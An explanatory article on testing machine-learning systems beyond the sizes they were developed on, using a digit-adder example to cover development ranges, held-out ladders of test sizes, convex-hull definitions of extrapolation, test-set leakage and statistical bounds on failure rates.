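# Testing automated systems beyond the range they were developed on, and reading their failures

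## Testing a system beyond the sizes it was built on

Developers often build an automated system on small problems, and people then use it on larger ones. Suppose developers build a system to add two whole numbers, using numbers of up to 20 digits, and it gets nearly every sum right. The same method of addition works for 100-digit numbers, but the system may get all, some or none of those longer sums right. Testing beyond the range means deliberately giving a system such larger problems and working out what the results show. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024) cites one case in which a model trained on 20-digit numbers was about 99% accurate on numbers of up to 100 digits.

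### How the adder gets built

If the adder is a neural network, then in *training* a computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers match a large set of worked sums. In *tuning*, people choose what training does not set, such as how large the network is, how fast its parameters change, and whether it writes the digits of an answer from the left or from the right. Developers usually end up with several candidates, and in *selection* they score them all on a fresh batch of sums and keep the best. In *testing*, the last step, they score the adder they kept on sums that played no part in any earlier step. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) applies this last condition strictly: anyone who makes a decision based on test results can no longer use that test to measure how well the system generalises.

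The test sums are drawn from a *distribution*, a rule for picking cases at random that fixes how likely each case is. "Numbers of up to 20 digits" does not specify a distribution. A developer could pick a length from 1 to 20 with equal chances and then fill in random digits, or could give every number below 10<sup>20</sup> the same chance. With the second method, nine in ten of the numbers have the full 20 digits and about one in ten billion has ten or fewer. A developer who used only that method could report a near-perfect score for an adder that cannot add 7 and 5.

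### What a test score guarantees

The developers want a test to tell them the adder's *expected error*, which is its average error over the whole distribution. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes this as the error one would find on an infinite stream of further examples from the same source. A test gives only the error on a finite sample. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the sample error is a valid measure of the expected error. The test cases must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; they must be drawn independently from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them.

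How many is enough has an exact answer. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, states the standard bound, which follows from a result in probability called Hoeffding's inequality. Score each sum 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and draw *m* test sums independently from the distribution of interest. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\text{observed error} - \text{expected error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

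With 1,000 test sums and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.043. So, at 95% confidence, an adder that gets 1% of those sums wrong has an expected error of at most 5.3%. With 10,000 sums, the margin shrinks to 1.4 percentage points.

This bound holds for any model and any training method, and applying it doesn't require knowing how the adder works. As Nickel stresses, it requires only that the test sums be drawn independently from the target distribution, which is the distribution the conclusion is about.

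That condition fails at 100 digits. The expected error weights each case by its probability, and a recipe for numbers of up to 20 digits gives every addition of 100-digit numbers a probability of zero. If we alter a perfect adder so that it answers 0 whenever either number has more than 20 digits, its expected error doesn't change, and no test from the old recipe, however large, can distinguish it from the perfect one.

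Each size needs its own score, even when long sums are mixed into the data. If one sum in every hundred has 100 digits, the bound covers only the average accuracy over the mixture, and an adder that fails every 100-digit sum can still score 99%.

Researchers call a case *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a different distribution than the cases the developers used, and a difference in length alone can be enough. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents and then used by ordinary people, whose sentences may be longer or shorter. He calls this kind of generalisation unsolvable without assumptions about the task. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, agree that one has to restrict the kinds and degrees of shift for the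 problem to make sense. Addition is an easier case because its definition fixes the right answer at every length. The task is therefore the same at 100 digits as at 20, but the adder's method may not work at both lengths.

### Sizes, ranges and ladders

A *size parameter* is a number that fixes how large or hard a test case is. For the adder, the obvious choice is the number of digits, but each of the two numbers being added has its own length. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) counts a pair as unseen if at least one of its numbers is longer than the training numbers. A system that adds lists of numbers has another size parameter, the length of the list, and it can pass a test that varies one parameter but fail a test that varies another. The neural networks in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*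 (2019) did well at adding larger numbers than those in training but failed completely when they had to add more numbers at once than in training.

The *development range* consists of all parameter values that influenced any choice in training, tuning, debugging or selecting the system. For the adder, it is 1 to 20 digits, provided nobody used longer sums to make any of those choices. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry* used a small set of longer sequences to choose which saved copy of its model to keep, so those lengths are part of its development range.

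*Interpolation* is performance on unseen cases inside the development range, and *extrapolation* is performance at parameter values outside it. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) makes the same distinction for the values of numbers, between held-out values within the training range and values above the largest training number or below the smallest. It also describes a common remedy for poor extrapolation, which is to add larger numbers to the training data. This often helps, but it works by extending the range so that what was extrapolation becomes interpolation, and it leaves open how the system performs beyond the new range.

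Randomly splitting the available cases into training and test sets measures only interpolation. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) explains that such a test is easy to pass because both sets thinly cover the whole space of inputs. Most test sums therefore have a close neighbour among the training sums, and the model only has to fill small gaps. When the researchers removed a solid block of values from training and tested on it, accuracy on whole answers dropped by 4 to 6 percentage points. The block still lay within the overall range, so even interpolation gets harder as the gaps widen.

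Extrapolation is only one way to leave the distribution a system was built on. A test that uses only 20-digit numbers made of nines stays within the adder's range, but its digits are chosen very differently from random ones.

A *rung* is one parameter value, or one combination of values, at which developers test the system, such as two 40-digit numbers, or a 40-digit number and a 5-digit one. A *held-out ladder* is an ordered series of rungs that the developers fix in advance, that extends beyond the development range, and that nobody uses to make choices about the system. For the adder, it might be 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 100 digits, with 1,000 random sums at each. Nickel's bound applies to each rung separately. At 95% confidence, a score on 1,000 random 60-digit sums is within 4.3 points of the system's true accuracy on such sums, but by itself it doesn't establish anything about accuracy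 on 61-digit sums.

Ideally, at the top of the ladder is a *general rule*, a single procedure that is correct for every value of the parameter. In school addition, for example, one starts with the rightmost column, adds its two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest, and moves one column to the left, continuing until there are no digits and no carry left. These instructions don't depend on how long the numbers are.

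### Why test beyond the range at all

The practical reason to test a system beyond the sizes it was built on is that people use systems at those sizes. Electric power grids are an example. Engineers measure a grid's size by its number of buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026), the largest systems in the literature on AI agents for grid studies have about 100 to 200 buses, whereas a mid-sized utility has about 1,000 and a large transmission operator about 10,000. A utility deciding whether to use such an agent would learn little from its score at 100 buses. Given these sizes, the researchers tested their agent at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 buses, the last as a stretch target for transmission and local distribution together.

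The other reason is diagnostic. Very different procedures can agree on every case inside the range and part only outside it. Consider three ways to build the adder:

- A stored table for each of the 20 columns, giving the result for every pair of digits with and without a carry. That is 200 entries per column and 4,000 in all. There is no table for a 21st column, so the adder ignores any digits there.
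- A short program that keeps each number, and the sum, in a 128-bit unit of computer memory. Such a unit holds whole numbers up to about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and larger sums overflow.
- The school rule, with no limit on the number of columns.

| Adder | Two numbers of up to 20 digits | Two numbers of 21 to 38 digits | Two numbers of 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column tables | always right | always wrong | always wrong |
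| 128-bit program | always right | always right | always wrong |
| School rule | always right | always right | always right |

All three have an expected error of zero inside the range, so no test there can distinguish them. In a test at 30 digits, the column tables fail, but the 128-bit shortcut still looks like a general rule. Only tests at about 40 digits or more reveal the shortcut, so testing beyond the range has to cover a series of sizes, not just one size past the edge.

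Real models behave much like the column tables. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) describes language models whose training numbers were all below 10<sup>11</sup>. On longer numbers, they consistently behaved as if the digits past the trained length were missing and added the rest. In a few cases the answer was exactly one larger than this truncated sum, which the paper connects with carrying. Because the mistakes were orderly, they suggest a procedure with the training length built into it.

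*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) argues that, because the rules of addition do not depend on length, one can easily verify whether a model has learned them by testing it on larger numbers than those in training. The researchers trained models on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on 60-digit numbers. The largest model, with about three billion parameters, succeeded on almost all of these tasks, and smaller models failed more often. Tests beyond the training range do provide evidence, unavailable from any score inside it, about whether a system has learned the rule. "Easily verify" is too strong, though, because a system can pass such a test without having learned the rule. The 128-bit program, developed on 20-digit numbers, would pass a test at 30 digits but fail on numbers too large for 128 bits.

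### Trained models and programs that agents write

So far the adder has mostly been a trained model, whose procedure is encoded in millions of parameters that nobody can simply read. The same questions arise for programs that an AI agent writes and tunes on small cases. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example. As *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains, the agent repeatedly proposes small changes to a short program, a test harness runs each version on a prescribed set of problem instances, and the agent keeps the changes that raise the score. That set is the program's development range, just as the training sums are the neural adder's.

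Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve in what they call a generalizer mode. They asked it for a program that solves a mathematical problem for any given size *n*, and scored each program over a range of *n*. They hoped that good solutions for small *n* would reveal a pattern that works for all *n*, and in some cases they did. The score alone cannot ensure that a program works for all *n*. If an agent wrote the adder and the harness scored it on sums of up to 20 digits, the 128-bit program and the school rule would both get the top score.

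People can read program code and sometimes prove it correct, but when they have only scores, they need test cases that played no part in selecting the system. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which studies agents that rewrite their own code, notes that the grades used to decide which rewrites to keep cannot by themselves establish that the improvements generalise. The researchers ran the agents on four external benchmarks that had never affected selection. The gains carried over, and some of the largest appeared on a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set. This is good evidence that the gains transfer to new kinds of task, but transfer to new sizes needs a separate test.

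### From a result to a claim about ability

When people see a system's scores across the ladder of sizes, they tend to conclude either that it lacks the ability, because it failed at size N, or that it has the general ability, because it passed at every size tried.

Both inferences appear in published work. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained a small network on additions of up to 7 digits, found that it failed at 8, and described the result as an inability to add at lengths outside its training. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization* tested a tiny model on numbers of up to 1,000 digits, found every answer correct, and put "arbitrary-length" in its title. (Both are small research models, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't show what current systems can do.) *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) generalizes from success more cautiously. It describes an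 AI-written program that constructs pairs of permutations (orderings of *n* objects), where a higher score is better. The program followed one formula at every tested *n* of the form 6*m* + 5, and the mathematicians wrote that "we imagine it likely does so in general". At *n* = 13, which does not have that form, the same program scored only 13, and a slightly altered version soon reached 21.

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a useful way to write such reasoning down. A measurement yields a substantive conclusion only together with further assumptions, and whoever draws the conclusion should state those assumptions and give some evidence for them. Without them, failing on longer sums doesn't show that a program lacks a general ability to add, and passing doesn't show that it has one. The adder supplies a counterexample to each inference. If the school-rule program writes its answer into a field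 that holds only 60 characters, it fails every 100-digit sum because the field is too short, although its procedure for adding is general. If the 128-bit program is tested on increasingly long sums that happen to stop at 38 digits, it passes every test even though it has no general ability to add.

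## What belongs to the development range

People can disagree about whether a 30-digit sum tests an adder beyond its development range, because some definitions of that range include only the sizes in the training data and others are wider. The better definition includes every value that influenced a choice. It therefore also covers the sizes developers used to fix bugs, choose between versions, try out a prompt (the instructions that a language model receives) and decide when to stop training.

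### Why choices count as much as training

Suppose developers train ten versions of the adder on sums of up to 20 digits, and every version has a true accuracy of 50% on 30-digit sums. They test each version on 100 such sums and keep the one with the highest score. By luck alone, that score will be about 58% on average. The developers can easily correct this by testing the chosen version on new 30-digit sums, where it will score about 50%.

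Fresh sums don't help if the versions really differ in the lengths they can handle. Suppose nine versions can add numbers of up to 20 digits and the tenth can add numbers of up to 30. The developers keep the tenth, which passes every 30-digit test they give it and fails at 31 digits. They never trained it on a 30-digit sum, but they chose it for its results at that length. Its success at 30 digits is real, but it is poor evidence about 31 or 100 digits, because they would have kept this version however it performed at those lengths.

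Developers can choose between two versions using a single report of "pass" or "fail" at 30 digits, and ten such reports can be enough to pick one version out of 1,024, even if the developers never see a 30-digit sum.

Developers usually know how large their users' problems are, but that knowledge puts a size in the range only if it shapes the program, so the wide definition does not cover everything. Suppose an engineer knows that people will add 100-digit numbers. If she makes the answer field just wide enough for 100-digit sums, the value 100 has shaped the program and belongs to its range. If she removes the limit on length altogether, she would have written the same program for users with 80-digit or 1,000-digit numbers, so her knowing about 100-digit numbers is no reason to include 100 in the range.

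### A program patched at size 30

An AI agent writes an addition program and tunes it on numbers of up to 20 digits. The agent then tests the program on 30-digit numbers, sees it fail, patches it, and runs it again, and this time it passes. Does this count as success beyond the development range?

The original program was developed on 1 to 20 digits, so its failure at 30 remains a valid result about extrapolation. Because that failure prompted the patch, the patched version is a second program whose development range also includes 30, and its pass at 30 is a result inside that range.

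The patch may have added ten columns to a table, inserted a special rule for numbers of exactly 30 digits, or removed a limit on length. Any of these would make the program pass at 30 digits. Someone who reads the code may see that the third patch is general, but the pass alone doesn't distinguish it from the other two. If the agent goes on to test and patch at 40, 60 and 100 digits, its program will pass at every size it tried, but all those sizes will be in the development range.

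If the program had passed at 30 on the first try, the score would be a genuine test, because no choice about the program had yet depended on 30. A reader needs the agent's log to check that it was the first try and that nobody ran twenty agents and reported only the one that passed.

The sizes from 21 to 29 fall between two parts of the second program's range. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers tests of trained agents in unfamiliar environments, counts values between two separate training ranges as interpolation. That label is reasonable, but it is little reason to expect success at these sizes, since the program with a special rule for exactly 30 digits would fail at 25.

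### A test set that guided development

The best-documented case of test results leaking into development involves VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Its makers wanted to catch models that answer from the wording of a question without using the picture. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped each type by answer, and randomly assigned whole groups to training or testing. If most training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most such test questions have the answer "no".

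Teney, Kafle and colleagues found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that one benchmark's test answers were roughly the inverse of its training answers, and that most published methods exploited this, by design or by accident. The benchmark also had no official validation set, a separate set of cases for making choices during development, so almost all researchers used the test set to choose between models.

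To show how much one could gain this way, Teney and colleagues built two baselines that don't use the picture. The random baseline draws answers at the frequencies they have in the training data for each question type. The inverted baseline weights each answer by one divided by its frequency, so answers that were rare in training become more likely. It drops the very rarest answers, which would otherwise dominate. The researchers scored both baselines on the test set and on 8,000 questions held out from the training data.

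| Accuracy (%) | Yes/no, held out from training | Yes/no, test | Number, held out from training | Number, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 70 | 26 | 33 | 9 |
| Inverted baseline | 55 | 83 | 11 | 49 |
| Ordinary trained model | 79 | 43 | 50 | 12 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | – | 73 | – | 31 |

Guessing at random with inverted answer frequencies beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It got almost none of the remaining questions right, which have over a thousand possible answers, and its overall test score was only 32%.

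Developers can also exploit the inversion unknowingly when they tune on test scores. Teney and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for giving the usual answer to a question when shown a random picture. They deliberately followed common practice and chose the penalty's strength by test score. The chosen strength raised overall test accuracy from 39% to 55%, above the 52% of the best earlier method. Accuracy on held-out training questions fell from 65% to 54%, so only the test scores gave a reason to choose that strength.

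They argue that peeking at the test data is more dangerous in out-of-distribution tests than in ordinary ones. In an ordinary test, the settings that suit the test data also suit the training data, so peeking gains little. When the two distributions differ, the best settings are likely to differ too, so peeking can gain a lot.

Many researchers missed the damage because they retrained their model on a more balanced dataset before measuring its ordinary accuracy. On that dataset, the random and inverted baselines get similar scores on yes/no questions, 66% and 64%. For the same reason, the finished adder should not be retrained between the 20-digit test and the 100-digit test.

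### A scheme that keeps the ranges apart

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest early example of a test with separate ranges. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The researchers used six simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged robot run, and varied two or three physical parameters in each. Every task had three versions:

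- In the *fixed* version, each parameter keeps its default value. In the pendulum task, for example, length and mass are both 1.
- In the *random* version, each attempt draws every parameter from an interval around the default, which for the pendulum is 0.75 to 1.25.
- In the *extreme* version, each attempt draws every parameter from two intervals on either side of the random one, here 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5.

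The researchers trained agents on each of the three versions (fixed, random and extreme) and tested them on all three, giving nine combinations. Each agent trained for 15,000 attempts (or, for one method, 7,500 pairs of attempts) and then took 1,000 test attempts. A test attempt was a success if the agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. Interpolation is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of the success rates for agents trained on fixed and tested on random, trained on fixed and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme.

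They compared two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, and combined each with two methods meant to help agents generalise. EPOpt learns mainly from the worst-scoring tenth of attempts. RL² gives the agent a memory of its recent actions and rewards so it can adapt to the environment it is in. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks. The RL² agents used recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, and the others used simpler feed-forward networks.

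| Success rate (%) | Fixed to fixed | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Averaged across tasks, every method did worse at extrapolation than at interpolation, and plain A2C extrapolated best. The size of the drop varied widely between tasks. PPO fell from 95% to 39% on the running robot, while A2C fell only from 100% to 94% on the cart and pole.

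The scheme meets the wide definition because Packer and colleagues chose each agent's settings by its success on the version it trained on, so no extreme value influenced an agent trained on the fixed or random version. The size of the drop is less informative because part of it was built into the test. They picked the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one.

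Values outside the range can be easier than those inside it, so a system can pass a test there without facing anything hard. In a task where a car must climb a hill, A2C scored 84% on interpolation and 90% on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues traced this to extreme settings in which a strong push carries the car up the hill in a few steps.

The later *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* lists 55 environments for such tests, including Packer and colleagues'. It rates a test as harder when more parameters lie outside their training ranges, and easier when training covered a wider spread of values. It also concludes that standard methods are unlikely to succeed at all on tests that require extrapolation. Plain A2C's 64% suggests that this conclusion is too strong for modest steps beyond the training range, such as testing on a pendulum of length 1.5 when training stopped at 1.25.

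### Several parameters at once

In the extreme version, every parameter is extreme at the same time, so a pendulum with an extreme length and an ordinary mass appears in neither the random nor the extreme version. On a square plot of length against mass, each running from 0.5 to 1.5, such mixed cases fill two-thirds of the area outside the random version. With the running robot's three parameters, they fill six-sevenths of the corresponding volume. So an agent can have a score for "extrapolation" although nobody has tested it on most of the settings just outside its range.

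Conversely, a case can be inside the range on each parameter but outside it on the combination. Suppose the adder's developers used only pairs of numbers of equal length, from 1 to 20 digits. Adding a 20-digit number to a 3-digit number involves two familiar lengths, but no such combination influenced development. With several parameters, the development range therefore has to be a set of combinations rather than a list of separate intervals.

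A common way to draw the boundary of such a set is the *convex hull*. On a flat sheet, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In general, the hull of the points *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub> contains every weighted average of them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \quad \text{with } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

A new case inside the hull or on its edge is interpolation, and any other case is extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) proposed this definition after finding no earlier one in the machine learning literature. With one size parameter, the hull of the lengths 1 to 20 is the interval from 1 to 20. For the equal-length pairs, the hull is the diagonal line from (1, 1) to (20, 20), so (20, 3) lies outside it.

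An example in the survey shows how easily intuition can misjudge whether a test case is inside the development range. An agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The survey classes the test case with both at 0.5 as "combinatorial interpolation", which it defines as lying inside the hull of the training cases. But this case is outside the hull, because its friction and gravity add up to 1, and they add up to at least 1.5 everywhere in the hull.

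### When every new case is extrapolation

The hull definition works well for two or three parameters. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies it to raw data, where each pixel of an image is a separate dimension, and concludes that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each a list of 1,000 independent random numbers. On any one of those numbers, a new example has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being higher or lower than every training example. The chance that it stays within the training range on all 1,000 numbers is about 14%. The other 86% of new examples are certainly outside the hull, and so are many of the 14%, because the hull is smaller than the box formed by those ranges.

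Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that makes this precise for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly 2<sup>d/2</sup>/*d*, which is about 50 examples for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. They found the same pattern in real images, using features from a trained network and ImageNet's million training images. 90% of test images fell inside the hull with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

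If nearly every new case counts as extrapolation, the word no longer distinguishes one new case from another. An adder trained on 100-digit sums would be extrapolating on almost every new 100-digit sum, because the two numbers being added have 200 digits in total and therefore 200 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that the hull definition does not predict how well a model will do on new cases and call for a better definition.

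Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had measured in the wrong space. He trained small networks to classify images and compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in the compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. This half of the reply is open to doubt because Balestriero and colleagues had already shown, for several other compression methods, that compression can make points appear to lie inside the hull when none of them do.

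He also found that the network classified test images correctly more often the closer they were to their nearest training image. This held both with the compression and with the original 128 numbers. Distance predicted errors better than whether the image was inside the hull did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also treats extrapolation as a matter of degree. It finds test images outside the hull even with 64 features, but only to a limited extent.

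For tests of size, the solution is to measure the range by a few named size parameters rather than by the raw input. If the parameters are the digit counts of the two numbers being added, a new 100-digit sum is the point (100, 100). That point is inside the range if the developers used such sums and outside it if they stopped at 20 digits. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is a reason to also state how far outside the range a test is, since 21 digits and 100 digits are both extrapolation but very different tests.

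### Language models with undisclosed training data

Testers can measure that distance only if they know which values the developers used. Many large language models are trained on data that their developers don't disclose, so outside testers can't tell where those models' development ranges end.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) dealt with a milder form of this problem. They assumed testers know the environment an agent trained in but have no record of its training, so they tested the agent in situations it could not have reached by any sequence of moves. In Amidar, a video game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid, they started a trained agent with one line already filled in. This put it slightly closer to finishing the level, but its score fell to about a tenth of what it usually scored.

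A language model may have been trained on very long sums, since a short program can generate millions of 100-digit examples. The assumption that nobody would train on sums that long is therefore only a guess. It becomes safer as the numbers get longer, and a sum too long for the model to process at once cannot have been a complete training example. But at those lengths, a model may fail for reasons unrelated to addition.

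A team that builds something around a language model knows the range over which it developed its own part of the system. If it wrote and adjusted its prompt using sums of up to 20 digits, then 100-digit sums are beyond the prompt's range, and testing them shows whether the prompt still works there. The team can report that the prompt's range was 1 to 20 digits and that the model's range is unknown.

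Fresh random cases of the same size can help detect memorisation, but they don't test a system beyond its development range. There are about 8 × 10<sup>39</sup> pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a randomly drawn pair is almost certainly new to any model. A correct answer then shows that the model did not simply recall it, and a model that does much better on published sums than on fresh ones of the same length has probably memorised some of the published ones. But even the adder with 20 column tables would pass a test of fresh 20-digit sums. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* makes the same point about environments that a program generates at random, where holding some back for testing shows little beyond the absence of memorisation. Testers have to change the size to get beyond the range, and if a language model then succeeds at 100 digits, only its developers can say whether it was extrapolating.

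## Designing a held-out series of larger cases

To plan a test beyond 20 digits, the adder's developers first choose the size parameter, which here is the number of digits in each of two equally long numbers. A good parameter is one that users will increase beyond the range the developers used, and that testers can change while keeping the rest of the task the same. If the sums became longer and also switched from digits to number words, testers couldn't tell which change had caused a failure.

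The developers should then record the development range from training settings, debugging logs and selection records, because people easily forget a single 30-digit sum someone tried while fixing a bug. Suppose the records confirm a range of 1 to 20 digits.

### Choosing the sizes

The series should include a few lengths from inside the development range, say 6, 13 and 20 digits, with new sums at each. If the adder scored 99% during development but scores 60% at these lengths, the fault is probably in the test. The test program may be feeding in the digits in the wrong order, for example, or misreading the answers. Without these cases, the developers could mistake such a fault for a failure to extrapolate.

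The other rungs lie beyond the range, and the developers can space them evenly or geometrically. Even spacing adds the same amount each time, which is useful when they expect failures just past the edge of the range or when users' problems fall in a narrow band of sizes. Geometric spacing multiplies by the same factor each time, which is useful when nobody knows at what scale the system will break. Starting from 20 digits, steps of ten take 98 rungs to reach 1,000, while doubling takes six rungs to reach 1,280. Doubling locates the limit less precisely, since an adder that passes at 640 digits and fails at 1,280 could have its limit anywhere between.

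For the adder, a mixture of small and large steps works well: 21, 24, 27 and 30 digits, then 41, 80, 161 and 320. The column tables described earlier fail at 21 digits, and the 128-bit program passes up to 30 and fails at 41.

The series includes odd lengths because a program that processes digits in pairs might drop the last digit of any odd-length number and still pass at 20, 40, 80 and 160. Real programs can depend on such patterns in the input size. The AI-written program for permutations followed one formula at every tested size of the form 6*m* + 5 but did poorly at 13, which is not of that form.

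### Fixing the plan and running it once

Before running anything beyond the range, the developers write down the rungs, the number of sums at each, the scoring rules and the stopping rule. The scoring rules have to cover whether one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong and how to treat missing or cut-off answers. If a task has several right answers, all of them should count as correct. The stopping rule prevents developers from stopping wherever the results look best. It might be to run every rung, or to stop after two rungs in a row without a correct answer.

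They then run the test once. Suppose the adder gets 90% of 41-digit sums right. It has a 7% chance of getting 25 out of 25. If the developers repeat the rung with new sums whenever it falls short, up to ten times in all, they have about a 53% chance of seeing a perfect score. Reporting only that score would be misleading.

If a run exposes a fault in the test itself, the developers can fix the test and repeat the whole series with new sums, provided they leave the adder unchanged and report both runs. If they change the adder in response to the results, the sizes they looked at become part of its development range.

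### Checks at every size

The series needs a reference solver, an independent method of producing or checking the right answer, that works at every size, including the largest. If the developers compute the correct sums with a 128-bit program, the reference overflows on 41-digit numbers and the test marks correct answers as wrong. They can guard against this by using two unrelated programs, or by subtracting one of the numbers from the reference sum and checking that the other remains.

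Each case must also have a solution. Every pair of numbers has a sum, but a puzzle or a scheduling problem may be impossible. One well-known dispute about reasoning models, covered in a later section, was partly about unsolvable puzzles. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports that many random settings of a task's parameters give problems that are trivial or unsolvable.

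The safest remedy is to start from a solution and build the problem around it. *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for cases in which a language model fills gaps in a schedule, using software tools to look up candidates and check rules. Its generator creates a complete schedule, derives rules that the schedule satisfies, and then hides some of the entries. It checks each case automatically and replaces any that fail.

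Limits on time, memory and output have to grow with the size of the case. Suppose a language model adds column by column and writes about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each column. It needs 300 tokens at 20 digits and 4,800 at 320. A fixed limit of 1,000 tokens would cut it off at about 66 digits, however well it adds. The work grows faster in other tasks, such as long multiplication, where doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples it. A sensible limit is several times what a correct solution needs at that size, and the testers should count answers that hit the limit separately from wrong answers.

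Yang and colleagues gave every case the same limit of 600 steps, whether the schedule had one gap or 21. The best model averaged 234 steps, while MiniMax M2.1 averaged 454 over all cases, including those with a single gap. Many of MiniMax M2.1's longest runs therefore probably reached the limit, which may partly explain its score on large cases.

Faults in the testing equipment also matter more as cases grow, because a larger case usually takes more operations. When Yang and colleagues made 10% of one model's tool calls fail at random, its performance fell at every level, especially on the larger cases. Testers should log these faults at each level so that they don't mistake them for failures of the system.

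### How many trials a size needs

Suppose the adder gets all 25 sums right at 41 digits. The textbook margin of error doesn't help here, because it is calculated from the observed failures and is zero when there are none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out this problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and add that exact bounds are not difficult to compute.

If the true failure rate at a rung is *p*, the chance of *n* independent passes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The exact 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is just 5%:

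$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For *n* = 25, this gives 11.3%. With any higher failure rate, 25 passes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*, or 12% for 25 passes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They stated it for more than 30 patients.

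Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does. One failure also matters a lot in a small test. In 25 trials, it raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 11.3% to 17.6%. These exact bounds are still much tighter than the general bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which is 27% even when all 25 trials pass.

The trials must be independent draws. Asking a language model the same 41-digit sum 25 times shows how consistently it answers that sum, but it counts as only one draw from the sums of that length.

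Like the Hoeffding bound, each exact bound applies only to the size the developers sampled. The 128-bit program could pass a million sums at 38 digits, which gives a bound of 0.0003%, and still fail every sum at 40 digits.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose the developers can afford 300 sums in total. They can test a few sizes thoroughly or many sizes lightly.

| Rungs | Sums per rung | 95% upper bound on the failure rate at a rung with no failures | Chance of seeing a failure at a rung where 5% of sums fail |
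|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3.0% | 99% |
| 6 | 50 | 5.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 25 | 11.3% | 72% |
| 30 | 10 | 25.9% | 40% |

The best split depends on how the system is likely to fail. The 128-bit program gets every sum wrong past its limit, so one sum per rung is enough to reveal the failure, and extra rungs locate the limit more precisely. A neural network may fail on 5% of sums at one length and 10% at the next. Measuring this gradual decline takes many sums per rung. If users need one particular size, it makes sense to use half the budget on that size.

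The developers can also test in two stages. They might run 10 sums at each of 15 rungs, then run the remaining 150 at the rungs on either side of the first failure. This doesn't compromise the test as long as they wrote down their rule for choosing rungs in advance and leave the adder unchanged. They should estimate the failure rates at those rungs from the second batch alone, because they used the first batch to choose them.

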